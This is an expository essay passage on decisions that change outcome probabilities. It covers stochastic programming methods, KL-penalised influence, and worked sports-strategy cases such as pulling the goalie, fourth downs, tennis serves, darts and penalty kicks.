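Many planning problems have two stages. For example, a company builds factories, learns what demand will be, and then decides how much to produce. Operations researchers call this a two-stage stochastic program, and usually represent the uncertainty by a list of *scenarios*, each with a probability. The first decision can change when the company learns something, as when drilling reveals the size of an oil field, or it can change the probabilities of the scenarios.

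In the second case the two stages interact. Suppose that a company can build a new plant and run an advertising campaign, each at any scale from 0 to 1. A full-scale plant costs 4, and earns 10 if demand is high and nothing if it is low. A full campaign costs 3. The chance of high demand is 0.2 + 0.6y, where y is the scale of the campaign. If x is the scale of the plant, the expected profit is

10x(0.2 + 0.6y) − 4x − 3y = 6xy − 2x − 3y.

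Building the plant without advertising loses 2, and advertising without the plant loses 3, but doing both makes a profit of 1. A company that currently does neither and considers one change at a time will stay as it is. The difficulty comes from the product xy, which arises because the campaign changes the probability of an outcome and the plant changes the value of that outcome.

Hellemo, Barton and Tomasgard (2018) set out several ways to write scenario probabilities as functions of decisions. *The L-Shaped Method for Stochastic Programs with Decision-Dependent Uncertainty* (Pantuso and Hewitt, 2025) discusses their work. Here p₀(s) is the original probability of scenario s, and the company chooses y in the first stage.

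| Formulation | Probability of scenario s |
|---|---|
| Scaling | y · p₀(s) for a chosen group of scenarios, with the others rescaled so that the total is 1 |
| Mixing | Σᵢ yᵢ · pᵢ(s), where the company chooses the weights yᵢ on several distributions pᵢ |
| Changing a parameter | the probability of an interval under, for example, a normal distribution with mean y |

Mixing suits a population made up of several groups whose relative sizes the company can pay to change. All three formulations multiply probabilities by second-stage decisions, so they contain products like xy.

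Once y is fixed, however, the scaling and mixing formulations become ordinary stochastic programs. Hellemo and colleagues used this in tests on investment in power generation. Their solver splits the range of possible decisions into parts, calculates an upper limit on how good the decisions in each part could be, and discards any part whose limit is below the best result found so far. In the advertising example, no plan with a campaign at half scale or less can make a profit, so the solver can discard that half of the range once it has found the plan that earns 1. In the tests, the solver was much faster when it first split the range of the variables that control the probabilities. It solved the scaling and mixing problems completely or nearly so within an hour. It also found good solutions when the company could change the parameters of a distribution, but often couldn't prove within that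 time that they were the best.

### A separate set of cuts for each distribution

Pantuso and Hewitt consider problems in which the first decision selects one of a finite number of distributions. They extend the *L-shaped method*, which Richard Van Slyke and Roger Wets published in 1969 for fixed distributions. That method estimates the expected cost of the second stage and raises the estimate where it is too low by adding *cuts*, which are straight lines that never rise above the true cost. If the distribution is fixed and the second stage is linear, the cost is convex, so each cut is valid for every decision. But the cost can jump when the decision changes the distribution, and a cut that is valid for one distribution may be wrong for another. Pantuso and Hewitt therefore apply each cut only to decisions that select the distribution it came from.

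In their worked example, the agent chooses a number x to minimise x plus the expected later cost. One distribution applies if x is between 0.5 and 3, and another if x is between 3.5 and 10. The method starts with an estimated later cost of zero and tries x = 0.5, which gives a cut, or lower bound on the later cost, of 6.4 − x in the lower range. It then tries x = 3.5, which gives a cut of 15.6 − x in the upper range. This single cut rules out the second distribution, because any choice in the upper range must have a total cost of at least 15.6. The method next tries x = 3, where the estimated later cost of 3.4 is too low, and adds the cut 5 + 0.4x. Finally, it tries x = 1, where the estimated later cost of 5.4 is correct, so it stops with a total of 6.4.

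Pantuso and Hewitt tested the method on three production-planning problems in which each factory's planned output affects the distribution of its yield. With seven factories and five production levels each, there are 5⁷ = 78,125 possible distributions. They compared it with CPLEX, a commercial solver, on 2,480 randomly generated cases with a limit of 30 minutes each.

| Problem | Solved by the extended L-shaped method | Solved by CPLEX |
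|---|---|---|
| One market | 100% | 90.57% |
| Several markets, transport cost per unit | 96.25% | 31.75% |
| Several markets, production in batches, transport cost per vehicle | 100% | 49.88% |

The new method used one processor thread, while CPLEX used up to 32. All the cases that the new method failed to solve had 3,125 distributions. CPLEX had to work from a full list of every scenario in every distribution, and it often ran out of memory. The tests are therefore good evidence that an agent shouldn't write the problem out in full, but they don't compare the new method with other specialised ones. If the probabilities vary continuously with the decision, the agent also has to divide its options into regions and treat the probabilities as constant within each region.

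In *Solution of Stochastic Facility Location Problems with Combinatorially many Decision-Dependent Distributions*, Pantuso applies the method to choosing where to open facilities. Proximity affects demand, and he cites an estimate that customers spend 1.9% more when the distance to a shop falls by 10%. If demand depends on which neighbourhoods have an open facility, three neighbourhoods give eight possible distributions and 17 give 131,072. He reports solving problems with hundreds of thousands of scenarios within minutes.

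### Hedging against errors about influence

All these methods assume that the agent knows p(o|a), but it usually has only an estimate. An agent that picks the action with the highest estimated value will tend to pick one whose value it has overestimated, a problem known as the *optimiser's curse*. A more cautious approach, *distributionally robust optimisation*, applies the maxmin rule to a set of distributions around the estimate.

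If the action changes the odds, the set has to depend on the action too. Suppose the athlete uses the same set for both actions and allows any chance of winning from 0.25 to 0.75. The worst case is a 0.25 chance for both, so training has a value of 2 and resting 4. Resting is better by 2 again, because a shared set brings back the assumption that training doesn't affect her chances. If she instead allows 0.6 to 0.8 after training and 0.25 to 0.35 after resting, the worst-case values are 4.8 and 4, so she trains.

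Rahimian and Mehrotra (2026), in *On the Relevance of Incorporating Decision Dependence in Distributional Ambiguity*, tested such sets on two problems. In the first, a seller sets prices and stock levels for several products, and raising the price of one product lowers its own demand and may raise demand for the others. The seller has a formula for average demand at each set of prices and allows for errors around it. In the second, demand depends on where a company opens facilities. Compared with sets that ignore the decision, sets that depend on it reduced the seller's disappointment after the decision by up to 65% on average. They improved results on new data by up to 11% on average for the seller and 7% for the facilities. The calculations took 2 to 25 times as long for medium and large versions of the seller's problem, and 2 to 12 times as long for the facilities.

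Hedging can also keep an agent from learning about actions it has rarely tried, and faster computers can't fix this. An agent usually knows least about these actions, so it allows the widest range of odds for them. If the athlete has hardly ever trained and thinks that her chance of winning after training could be as low as 0.45, the worst case for training is 3.6, so she will rest and collect no more evidence about training.

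### Choosing the odds and paying for the change

One version of the problem is easy enough to solve by hand. Suppose that outcomes have default probabilities p₀(o) if the agent does nothing. The agent can choose any other distribution p, but pays k times the *Kullback–Leibler divergence* of p from p₀, a standard measure of how much two distributions differ. It therefore maximises

Σₒ p(o) · u(o) − k · Σₒ p(o) · log[p(o)/p₀(o)].

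This is a case of Sinander's formulation, in which the agent chooses a distribution directly at a cost c(p). The first sum is linear in p and the divergence is convex, so the whole expression is concave and has a single peak.

To find the peak, add a multiplier λ for the requirement that the probabilities sum to 1, and set the derivative with respect to each p(o) to zero:

u(o) − k · log[p(o)/p₀(o)] − k − λ = 0.

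Solving for p(o) gives p₀(o) · exp(u(o)/k) times a constant that is the same for every outcome. The best distribution is therefore

p*(o) = p₀(o) · exp(u(o)/k) / Z, where Z = Σₒ p₀(o) · exp(u(o)/k).

Substituting p* back into the objective gives a net value of k · log Z.

Suppose an agent has a default chance of winning of 0.3, a win is worth 1, a loss is worth 0 and k is 0.5. Then exp(1/0.5) is about 7.39, so Z = 0.3 × 7.39 + 0.7 = 2.917. The best chance of winning is 2.217/2.917 = 0.76, and the net value is 0.5 × log 2.917 = 0.535.

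| Chance of winning | Cost | Net value |
|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 0 | 0.300 |
| 0.50 | 0.044 | 0.456 |
| 0.76 | 0.225 | 0.535 |
| 0.90 | 0.397 | 0.503 |
| 1 | 0.602 | 0.398 |

The solution is simpler in terms of odds, the chance of winning divided by the chance of losing. The agent multiplies its default odds by exp(w/k), where w is the value of a win. Here the odds rise from 0.43 to 3.17. A larger k penalises influence more heavily, so the best chance of winning would be only 0.34 if k were 5, but above 0.999 if k were 0.1. The agent never makes a win certain, and it can't produce an outcome whose default probability is zero, because the penalty would be infinite.

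With more than two outcomes, the agent may make a fairly good outcome less likely. Suppose the default chances of a win, a draw and a loss are 0.3, 0.3 and 0.4, and a draw is worth 0.5. With k at 0.5, the best chances are about 0.65, 0.24 and 0.12. Draws become less likely, even though a draw is worth more than the default average of 0.45, because the agent shifts probability towards wins.

The economists Lars-Göran Mattsson and Jörgen Weibull derived this kind of rule in 2002, in a model of people who have to make an effort to carry out the choice they intend. It resembles the *logit* formula that economists often use to predict choices, but also includes the default probabilities. From 2006, Emanuel Todorov applied the same penalty to sequences of decisions, in which an agent incurs it at each step for changing the probabilities of what happens next. Such problems normally require a maximisation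 at every step. With this penalty, the agent can instead divide each value by k and take the exponential, which Todorov called desirability. The desirability of a position is the average desirability of the next positions under the default probabilities, multiplied by a factor for any immediate reward. The agent can therefore find all the values by solving linear equations.

Suppose the agent has to succeed twice in a row to win the prize of 1, with a default chance of 0.3 each time. After one success, its desirability is 2.917, as before. After a failure, its value is 0 and its desirability is 1. At the start, its desirability is 0.3 × 2.917 + 0.7 × 1 = 1.575, which gives a value of 0.5 × log 1.575 = 0.227. The agent raises its chance of success to 0.56 on the first attempt and 0.76 on the second. It raises the chance less on the first attempt because a first success is worth only 0.535,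 whereas a second one is worth the full prize.

The divergence is a natural measure of cost in some settings. For example, if the default outcome is normally distributed with standard deviation σ, shifting its mean by d costs k · d²/(2σ²), so the cost rises with the square of the shift, as economists often assume the cost of effort does. The formula also applies only if the agent can choose any distribution. The net value of a distribution p is k · log Z minus k times the divergence of p from p*, so an agent with limited options should choose the available distribution with the smallest divergence from p*. This distribution may be hard to find if the options are irregular.

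In other settings, a divergence cost predicts the wrong behaviour. The athlete whose chance of winning is an S-shaped function of her effort should make no effort until the prize reaches about 8, when her best effort jumps to 6.8. An agent with a divergence cost would respond to any prize, however small, and raise its chance of winning smoothly as the prize grew. A coach who used that model for the athlete would expect a slightly larger prize to produce slightly more effort, but it would produce no extra effort below the jump and far more at the jump.

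## Playing to win a match rather than to score points

A basketball team is two points behind and has time for one more shot. A shot from close range is worth two points and goes in 50% of the time. A shot from behind the three-point line goes in 33% of the time. The expected points are almost equal, at 1.0 and 0.99. But a two-pointer only ties the game, so a team that tries one has a 25% chance of winning, assuming overtime is an even contest. A three-pointer wins the game, so a team that tries one has a 33% chance.

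The same calculation for other scores gives these chances of winning.

| Score before the shot | Two-pointer | Three-pointer |
|---|---|---|
| Level | 75% | 66.5% |
| One behind | 50% | 33% |
| Two behind | 25% | 33% |
| Three behind | 0% | 16.5% |

The players' accuracy is the same in every row, so each shot's expected points stay the same, but the shot more likely to win the match changes. A team that maximised expected points would always take the two-pointer, which is the wrong choice in the last two rows.

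### Why being behind makes risk attractive

If a team cares only about whether it wins, its best action is the one with the highest chance of winning, however much it dislikes losing. Its attitude to risk makes no difference because there are only two outcomes.

It does follow, however, that the team should want more or less risk in *points* depending on the score. Suppose the final margin is normally distributed, and the team can choose a cautious style with a standard deviation of 10 points or a wild one with a standard deviation of 20.

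| Average final margin | Chance of winning, cautious | Chance of winning, wild |
|---|---|---|
| 5 behind | 31% | 40% |
| Level | 50% | 50% |
| 5 ahead | 69% | 60% |

A team that expects to lose by 5 needs an unusual result to win, and the wild style makes unusual results more common. Many of these are heavy defeats, but a heavy defeat counts the same as a narrow one. The wild style wins more often even if it lowers the team's average result, as long as the average loss is less than 10. A team that expects to win by 5 has reason to be cautious, because more unusual results would make it lose more often.

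Being behind tends to favour risk, but not always, because a single score can be worth more than one point. A basketball team that is one point behind should take the safer shot, since two points are enough. Risk is attractive when the safe play would not gain enough points even if it succeeded.

### Working backwards from the end

Most plays don't end a match, so their value depends on what can happen afterwards. *Dynamic programming*, a method that the mathematician Richard Bellman developed in the 1950s, deals with this by starting at the end. Let W(s) be the chance of winning from position s, which includes the score, the time left and anything else that matters. At the end of the match, W is 1 if the team has won and 0 if it has lost. For every earlier position,

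W(s) = max over a of Σ p(s′|s, a) · W(s′),

where the sum runs over the positions s′ that may come next. Each position is worth the average value of the positions that follow it, under the best action. Knowing the values at the end gives the values one play before the end, then two plays before, and so on back to the start.

This is the formula with p(o|a), where the outcome of a play is the next position and its utility is the chance of winning from there. The team starts with only a preference for winning over losing, and the recursion turns that into a utility for every basket, goal or yard.

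For the basketball team on its last shot, being level is worth 0.5 and being one ahead is worth 1, so a three-pointer is worth twice as much as a two-pointer. If the team is two behind and will get one more shot after this one, while its opponents will get none, the table above gives a value of 0.33 after a miss, 0.75 after a two-pointer and 1 after a three-pointer. Compared with a miss, the three-pointer is now worth 0.67 and the two-pointer 0.42, a ratio of 1.6, which is close to the ratio of 1.5 in points. Attempting the three-pointer is still slightly better, with a 55.1% chance of winning against 54%. Counting points is therefore a better guide with two shots left than with one, and in many sports it works well early in a match.

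### Reaching a target in an unfavourable game

In their 1965 book *How to Gamble If You Must*, Lester Dubins and Leonard Savage studied gamblers who care only about reaching a target. Suppose a gambler has $25 and needs $100, and anything less is useless to him. He can stake any part of his money on even-money bets, but his probability of winning each one is only 0.4.

*Bold play* means staking everything, or just enough to reach the target if that is less. The gambler stakes $25, and if he wins he stakes $50. He needs to win both bets, so he succeeds with probability 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16. If he stakes $1 at a time, he has almost no chance.

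| Stake | Average total staked | Chance of reaching $100 |
|---|---|---|
| Bold play | $45 | 16% |
| $25 each time | $63 | 12% |
| $5 each time | $124 | 0.2% |
| $1 each time | $125 | about 6 in 100 trillion |

The middle column explains the last one. Every dollar he stakes loses 20 cents on average, and he finishes with either $100 or nothing. If S is the average total staked and P the chance of success, then

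100 · P = 25 − 0.2 · S.

The gambler can't improve the odds of a bet, so he can only reduce the total amount he bets. Bold play does that, and Dubins and Savage proved that no other strategy gives him a better chance of reaching his target, though others can equal it in some positions.

If each bet instead has a 0.6 chance of winning, small bets are better than bold play. Bold play succeeds 36% of the time, while staking $1 at a time succeeds more than 99.99% of the time. Likewise, a stronger player should prefer a match decided by many small plays to one decided by a few big ones, and a weaker player should prefer the opposite.

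Unlike the gambler, who can take as long as he likes, a team that is behind has limited time, so it may have to take risks even when the sides are equally good.

### When to pull the goalkeeper

An ice hockey team can replace its goalkeeper with an extra attacker at any time, which is known as pulling the goalie. The coach Art Ross usually gets the credit for trying it first, in a 1931 playoff match when his team was a goal behind with a minute left. Coaches have mostly waited until about the last minute ever since.

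Asness and Brown (2018), in *Pulling the Goalie*, used dynamic programming to work out when a team should pull its goalie. They took scoring rates from the 2015–16 National Hockey League season and divided the match into ten-second intervals.

| Chance in ten seconds | Goalkeeper in place | Goalkeeper pulled |
|---|---|---|
| The team scores | 0.65% | 1.97% |
| The opponents score | 0.65% | 4.30% |

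Pulling the goalkeeper triples the team's chance of scoring but multiplies the opponents' chance by more than six. A coach who wanted the best expected goal difference would never do it. But the league awards two points for a win and none for a defeat in normal time, whatever the margin. Asness and Brown count a draw at the end of normal time as worth 1.5 points, because the loser in overtime still gets one.

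Their recursion amounts to a simple comparison. Let G be what the team would gain in expected standings points by scoring now, and L what it would lose by conceding. Pulling the goalkeeper adds 1.32 percentage points to the chance of gaining G and 3.65 to the chance of losing L, so it is worthwhile when

1.32 · G > 3.65 · L,

or when G is more than about 2.8 times L. In the last ten seconds, a team that is one goal behind has nothing to lose by conceding, so L is zero. With more time left, a second goal against it does some harm, because the team might have equalised without taking the risk. Working backwards, Asness and Brown find that a team should pull its goalkeeper at these times.

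| Goals behind | Time left |
|---|---|
| One | 6:10 |
| Two | 13:00 |
| Three | 23:40 |
| Four or more | Any time |

A team that is two goals behind and scores with ten minutes left should put its goalkeeper back and pull him again with 6:10 left. For a team one goal behind, the gain from pulling is largest with 4:20 left, when it is worth 0.18 standings points compared with never pulling. The estimated gain over an 82-match season is about four points, enough to have changed which teams reached the playoffs.

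The best time to pull the goalie depends on the scoring rates. If every rate doubled, a team one goal behind should wait until about three minutes from the end. If every rate halved, it should pull the goalie with more than twelve minutes left, because a team needs longer to have a reasonable chance of scoring when goals are rare. Most earlier studies recommended times between about one and a half and four minutes from the end, largely because they used data from a period with more goals, especially into empty nets. When Asness and Brown put the rates from a 1987 study by Erhan Erkut into their own model, they got 3:10 for the lowest rates and 1:40 for the highest, close to his 2:50 and 1:40.

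Asness and Brown's model ignores where the puck is. Zia Zaman had included this in 2001, and recommended pulling the goalie with 8:07 left if the puck is near the opponents' goal and 5:09 left if it is near the team's own. Chance's *A Modification to Pull the Goalie that Takes the State of Play* later added it to Asness and Brown's model. Their scoring rates also come from matches in which coaches pulled the goalie late. Teams that pulled with six minutes left might do worse, because their attackers would tire and opponents would practise shooting at an empty net. Still, if the extra attacker were 25% less productive than they assume, the best time to pull would be with about four minutes left, and he would have to be 60% less productive to justify waiting until the last minute. The case for pulling earlier than coaches usually do is therefore much stronger than the case for pulling at 6:10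 specifically.

### Kicking on fourth down

American football provides more data on the same kind of decision. A team has four plays, called downs, to move the ball ten yards, and it gets four more if it succeeds. On fourth down it can "go for it", which means trying to gain the remaining yards, but if it fails, its opponents take over where the play ends. It can instead punt, which usually gives the opponents the ball much further from scoring, or try a field goal, which is worth three points compared with about seven for a touchdown.

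The economist David Romer used this decision to test whether firms in a highly competitive business do what is best for them. Romer (2005), in *Do Firms Maximize?*, analysed 732 matches from the 1998 to 2000 seasons of the National Football League. He estimated the value of having a first down at each point on the field, using only first quarters, when the score and the clock have little influence on how teams play. His recursion counts points:

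V(i) = average of [net points before the next situation ± V(next situation)].

The sign is plus if the same team has the ball in the next situation and minus if its opponents do. One way to find the values is to start with zero for every position, calculate the averages from the 11,112 recorded situations, put the results back into the formula and repeat until they settle.

By these estimates, a first down on a team's own 1-yard line is worth −1.6 points, because the opponents are more likely to score next. The value reaches zero at about the 15-yard line and then rises by a point about every 18 yards. Kicking off to the opponents lowers a team's expected points by 0.6, so a field goal is worth 2.4 points overall and a touchdown 6.4.

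Consider a team on fourth down, two yards from the opponents' goal line. A field goal is almost certain to score three points, and going for it has about a three-sevenths chance of seven, so the expected immediate points are the same. But if the attempt fails, the opponents start next to their own goal line, which is worth about 1.5 points to the team that failed. With a success rate of 45%, the two options are worth

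go for it: 0.45 × 6.4 + 0.55 × 1.5 ≈ 3.7

field goal: about 2.4.

Going for it is better if it works more than 18% of the time. Going for it raises the chance of winning the match by about 3 percentage points, which is a lot for one play. Teams were in this position nine times in Romer's data and kicked every time.

Romer found that going for it on fourth down in a team's own half was better on average with less than about four yards to go. Around the opponents' 33-yard line, which is too close for a useful punt and rather far for a field goal, that threshold rose to almost ten yards. Teams kicked on 959 of the 1,068 fourth downs where he calculated that going for it was better, and went for it on only nine of the 1,604 where he favoured kicking.

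Teams want to win, so valuing plays in points could have biased these results. Romer checked this by combining the first-half scores of pairs of matches to make 26,718 artificial final scores that weren't distorted by late changes of tactics. Three extra points raised the chance of winning by 6.8 percentage points, and seven raised it by 16.2. Seven points were therefore worth 2.4 times as much as three in chances of winning, slightly more than the 2.33 times they are worth in points. So in the first quarter, a team that maximises points is very nearly maximising its chance of winning.

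Late in a match, maximising expected points is not the same as maximising the chance of winning. A team two points behind with time for one play should take a nearly certain field goal over a three-sevenths chance of a touchdown, although the expected points are equal. A team four points behind should try for the touchdown, because a field goal would still leave it behind. Romer therefore also looked at later fourth downs on which the team with the ball was at least four points behind but still in contention, since such teams had reason to take more risks than in the first quarter. Of these 3,065 plays, even the first-quarter values favoured going for it on 1,147, but teams did so on only 596.

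The most serious objection concerns the odds. Teams went for it on fourth down so rarely that Romer had to estimate their chances from 4,733 third-down plays. Klaassen and Magnus (2007), in *The efficiency of top agents*, report that a 2006 paper by Adams questioned this use of third-down plays and concluded that coaches might be deciding correctly. Romer had compared his estimates with 1,338 actual fourth-down attempts and found almost no difference on average, although those attempts may not be typical because coaches choose when to make them. *What was lost?*, a later study of fourth downs, points out that Romer didn't account for the ability of the teams. When he repeated the estimates without the most uneven third of matches, however, the values hardly changed. These are reasonable doubts about close decisions, but for kicking to be the better choice two yards from the goal line, the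 true success rate would have to be 18% rather than 45%.

### Why coaches are cautious

Romer estimated that better fourth-down decisions would raise a team's chance of winning a match by about 2.1 percentage points, or one extra win every three seasons. Coaches had good reason to want that win, since they earned around $3 million a year at the time and often lost their jobs.

Coaches may care about more than the result. Asness and Brown argue that teams reward coaches for looking competent as well as for winning. A coach who pulls his goalkeeper with ten minutes left and loses 5–0 will face harsh criticism, while one who waits until the last minute and loses 2–1 can say his players came close. In the terms used earlier, such a coach's preferences aren't outcome-based, because a defeat is worse for him after an unusual decision than after a conventional one. He may be maximising his own expected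 utility while lowering the team's.

Another possibility is that coaches, owners or fans dislike seeing the chance of winning fall during the match. Romer considers a team with one yard to go between its opponents' 35- and 40-yard lines, where teams kicked about half the time. A punt leaves a 51% chance of winning. Going for it raises the chance to 57% if it succeeds, which happens 64% of the time, and lowers it to 47% if it fails, for an average of 53.3%. To be indifferent between punting and going for it, a coach would have to give a fall in the chance of winning about three times as much weight as an equal rise.

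Or coaches may be mistaken, because they rely on experience and remember the failures. As a test, Romer suggested that data and calculation should gradually correct mistakes but wouldn't change a real preference for caution. Football teams have gone for it more often since the late 2010s, and Asness and Brown wrote in 2018 that hockey coaches had recently started pulling their goalkeepers earlier, though still much too late. Both changes suggest that mistakes were part of the explanation, but concern for reputation may also have contributed, since a coach risks less criticism for an unusual decision once other coaches are making it too.

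### How hard to serve

Tennis players seem to come closer to the best strategy. A server has two attempts to put the ball into play and loses the point if both fail. A harder serve is more likely to win the point if it lands in, but less likely to land in. Klaassen and Magnus let x be the chance that a serve lands in and y(x) the chance of then winning the point, so a single serve wins with probability w(x) = x · y(x). With a first serve x₁ and a second serve x₂, the server wins the point with probability

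w(x₁) + (1 − x₁) · w(x₂).

No serve follows the second one, so the player should choose the x₂ that maximises w. A fault on the first serve does less harm, because the player still has the second serve, which wins with probability w(x₂). The probability of winning the point is highest where w′(x₁) = w(x₂). The slope of w is positive there, so the first serve should be harder than the one that would win most often by itself.

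In one illustration, a serve that lands in with probability x wins the point with probability y(x) = (2.4 − x³)/3 when it does. The best second serve lands in 84.3% of the time and the best first serve only 60.4%. With these serves, the server wins 63.9% of points and double-faults on 6.2%, so a player in this example who never double-faulted would be serving too cautiously.

Klaassen and Magnus used singles matches at Wimbledon from 1992 to 1995. On average, men put in 59.5% of first serves and 86.4% of second serves, and won 74.0% of points when the first serve landed in and 59.4% when the second did. Each player's record gives only two points on the curve y(x), one for each serve, but finding the best strategy requires the curve's shape. Klaassen and Magnus estimated that servers won 1.1% fewer points than they could have in the men's game and 2.0% fewer in the women's. They conclude that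 serving optimally could raise a player's chance of winning a match by 2.4 percentage points for men and 3.2 for women.

The losses may be larger than this, because two points on a curve don't determine how much it bends, and Klaassen and Magnus chose the curvature that made the players look most efficient. The gain in the chance of winning a match is about the same size as the 2.1 percentage points Romer found for football, yet Romer rejected the idea that coaches maximise, while Klaassen and Magnus describe the inefficiencies as small. A server makes a slight error on many points, whereas a coach makes a larger one on a few plays.

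Points in a tennis match aren't equally valuable. In the 2019 Wimbledon final, Roger Federer won 14 more points than Novak Djokovic and lost. The serving model assumes that whichever strategy wins the most points also wins the most matches. That is right if points are independent and effort on one point doesn't leave a player with less energy for later ones, because the player then never gains by lowering the chance of winning the current point.

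The recursion shows how much each point matters. Suppose the server wins 65% of points. At 40–0, the receiver has a 1.0% chance of winning the game, which rises to 2.8% if he wins the next point and drops to zero if he loses it. At 30–40, he wins the game if he wins the point and still has a 22% chance if he loses it. Winning the point rather than losing it therefore adds 2.8 percentage points to his chance of winning the game at 40–0 and 78 at 30–40, so the same improvement in his chance of winning a point raises his chance of winning the game about 28 times as much at 30–40 as at 40–0.

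If effort tires a tennis player, he should save it for the points that most affect his chance of winning the match. *Rules create unequal rewards* (2026) finds that top players reduce their effort when they are far behind in a game, especially when receiving. A receiver who tried less at 40–0 would look inefficient to someone who only counted points.

### Darts as a race

Choosing the aim with the highest expected score is only part of playing darts. In 501, the usual form of the game, each player starts with 501 points and subtracts what he scores, throwing three darts per turn. The first to reach exactly zero wins, but the last dart must land in a double, which is either a section of the thin outer ring or the inner bullseye. If a player overshoots or leaves himself on 1, his turn doesn't count.

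Earlier researchers looked for the strategy that finishes in the fewest turns on average. In *Play Like the Pros?*, Martin Haugh and Chun Wang instead maximised the chance of finishing before the opponent. A position in their recursion consists of both players' scores, whose turn it is, how many darts remain and what the player has already scored in the turn. One player's problem has about 45 million positions, and they allowed about 90,000 targets in each. They found one player's best response to the other's strategy, then the other's best response to that, and repeated this until neither could improve, which usually took two or three rounds.

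In one of their examples, Gary Anderson needs 50 and has one dart left in his turn. If his opponent Nathan Aspinall also needs 50, Aspinall will probably finish on his next turn, so Anderson should aim at the inner bullseye, a small target worth 50. He then wins 46.8% of the time, and any other target is much worse. If Aspinall needs 150, Anderson will probably get another turn, so he should aim for a single 10, which leaves him three darts at the double 20. Anderson then wins 78.6% of the time, according to an article Haugh wrote for Imperial College Business School. Aiming at the bullseye instead would lower his chance of winning by 1.8 percentage points. A player trying to finish in the fewest turns would aim at the bullseye in both cases.

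Using 2019 data on the top 16 professionals, Haugh and Wang found that taking account of the opponent in this way adds only 0.2 to 0.6 percentage points to the chance of winning a leg (a single game). Over a match of up to 35 legs, the gain can reach 2.3 percentage points. The two objectives are nearly the same for most of a leg, because both players want to score heavily until they are close to finishing.

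The best target also depends on who is throwing. In 2018 Peter Wright needed 18 and his opponent needed 20. Commentators expected Wright to aim at the double 9, but he hit a single 2 to leave the double 8, missed twice and lost the leg. According to Haugh's article, Wright had a 71.4% chance of winning with his choice and 70.5% with the double 9. Michael Smith would have had a 70.3% chance with Wright's choice and 77.8% with the double 9.

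Wright's margin of 0.9 points is too small to settle the argument. In *An Empirical Bayes Approach for Estimating Skill Models for Professional Darts Players*, Haugh and Wang (2024) count 1,866 attempts at the ten odd-numbered doubles by all 16 players, or about 12 for each player at each double. They supplement these small samples with data from other players or other parts of the board, which is sensible but makes small differences between individuals uncertain. The calculation shows that Wright's choice was reasonable and that the commentators were wrong to treat it as an obvious mistake.

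### When the opponent can respond

In darts, an opponent can change which target is best but can't make it harder to hit. In many other sports, opponents can make an action less likely to succeed by preparing for it when they expect it, so its odds depend on how often the player uses it.

In a football penalty kick, the goalkeeper has to choose a side before he can see where the ball is going. Suppose the kicker is a little stronger on the right and his chances of scoring are as follows, with left and right from his point of view.

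| | Keeper dives left | Keeper dives right |
|---|---|---|
| Kick left | 60% | 90% |
| Kick right | 90% | 70% |

If the kicker always kicks right, the keeper will always dive right, and the kicker will score 70% of the time. If he always kicks left, he will score 60% of the time. If he instead kicks left with probability k, he scores with probability 0.9 − 0.3k when the keeper dives left and 0.7 + 0.2k when the keeper dives right. A keeper who knows k will dive whichever way makes a goal less likely, so the kicker wants to make the lower of these two probabilities as high as possible. He does this at k = 0.4, where the two are equal and he scores 78% of the time whichever way the keeper dives.

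Choosing at random with fixed probabilities is called a *mixed strategy*. The keeper should also mix, diving left 40% of the time, so that kicks to either side score 78% of the time. Neither player can do better by changing only his own probabilities. The kicker doesn't need to toss a coin, as long as the keeper can't predict where he will kick.

Choosing a technique by coin toss only gave the earlier free-throw shooter an average of the two success rates. The kicker's mixture does better than either pure choice because it stops the keeper from preparing. Because the keeper can prepare, the kicker also can't treat his record as a fixed p(o|a). In his records, 78% of kicks to the right went in, but if he therefore kicks only to the right, that figure will fall to 70%.

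Success rates can also hide the benefit of practice. Suppose the kicker practises kicking to the left until he scores 70% of the time there when the keeper guesses correctly. Both players should now choose left half the time, and kicks to either side score 80% of the time. Practising on the left has also made kicks to the right more successful, because the keeper can no longer guard that side as often. Someone who compared the two sides' success rates would find no difference and might conclude that the practice had achieved nothing.

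Researchers test whether players mix well by checking whether each option succeeds equally often. Pierre-André Chiappori, Steven Levitt and Timothy Groseclose did this for penalty kicks in 2002, and Mark Walker and John Wooders did it in 2001 for tennis serves to the receiver's left and right. Klaassen and Magnus report that both results were consistent with optimal play. Walker and Wooders rejected the theory of optimal play for inexperienced card players and took this as evidence that experts mix better than novices, though the difference between the games might also explain the result.

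Equal success rates are weaker evidence than they seem, because large samples of one player's choices are rare. If a kicker takes 40 penalties to the left and 60 to the right, the difference between his two scoring rates has a standard error of about 8.5 percentage points. A kicker who was ten points worse on one side would usually pass a test for equal rates. Klaassen and Magnus also criticise the tennis study for considering only the direction of the first serve, and not speed, spin or the second serve.

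Opponents' responses also limit what a team can gain from the football and hockey calculations. If a team often goes for it on fourth down, its opponents will defend differently on third down because they know a short gain now helps the team. Romer expects the effect to be small, because his advice would change few plays and the attacking team can adjust too.

In the basketball example, the defenders' response matters much more. They know that a team two points behind wants a three-pointer. Suppose guarding the line cuts the long shot's success rate from 33% to 20% but raises the short shot's from 50% to 60%. Against defenders who always guard the line, the long shot wins 20% of the time and the short one 30%. The team should then mix the two shots, taking the three-pointer about 28% of the time, and it will win about 27% of the time instead of 33%.

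## Estimating how much an action changes the odds

Every method so far needs values for p(o|a), and these are harder to estimate than the chance of rain. Every day on record is evidence about rain, whether or not anyone carried an umbrella, because carrying one doesn't change the weather. But the athlete's chance of winning depends on whether she rests or trains, and she can observe how often she wins after resting only by resting. From 1,000 days of weather, we can estimate a probability near one half with a standard error of 1.6 percentage points. If an agent spreads 1,000 attempts evenly over ten actions, the standard error for each is 5 points. Most agents repeat what seems to work, so they know least about the actions they avoid.

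### Actions chosen for a reason

Suppose strong football teams succeed on 60% of fourth downs with two yards to go, and weak teams on 40%. Each group faces 100 such downs. The strong teams go for it 80 times and the weak teams 20 times, so the records contain 48 + 8 = 56 successes in 100 attempts. A weak team that needs a 50% chance to justify the attempt will go for it based on the 56% figure, although its own chance is 40%. This is *confounding*, in which a third factor, here team strength, affects both the choice of action and the result, as fitness did among the 200 athletes.

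Confounding can also make an action look worse than it is. Teams often gamble because they are losing late in a match, so a simple count would show that teams that gamble usually lose.

The usual remedy is to compare similar situations. Brill, Yurko and Wyner (2023), in *Analytics, have some humility*, estimate the chance of success on fourth down from the yards to go and a measure, based on betting odds, of how much better the attack is than the defence. But analysts can adjust only for recorded factors. The public data give the yards to go as a whole number, while a coach can see whether his team needs a full yard or a few inches. If he goes for it mainly when his team needs inches, the recorded success rate for "one yard" overstates the chance of gaining a full yard. The data also omit the play the coach has in mind, which can change the odds. For example, the Philadelphia Eagles' "tush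 push", in which players shove the quarterback forward from behind, works much more often than the average attempt at one yard.

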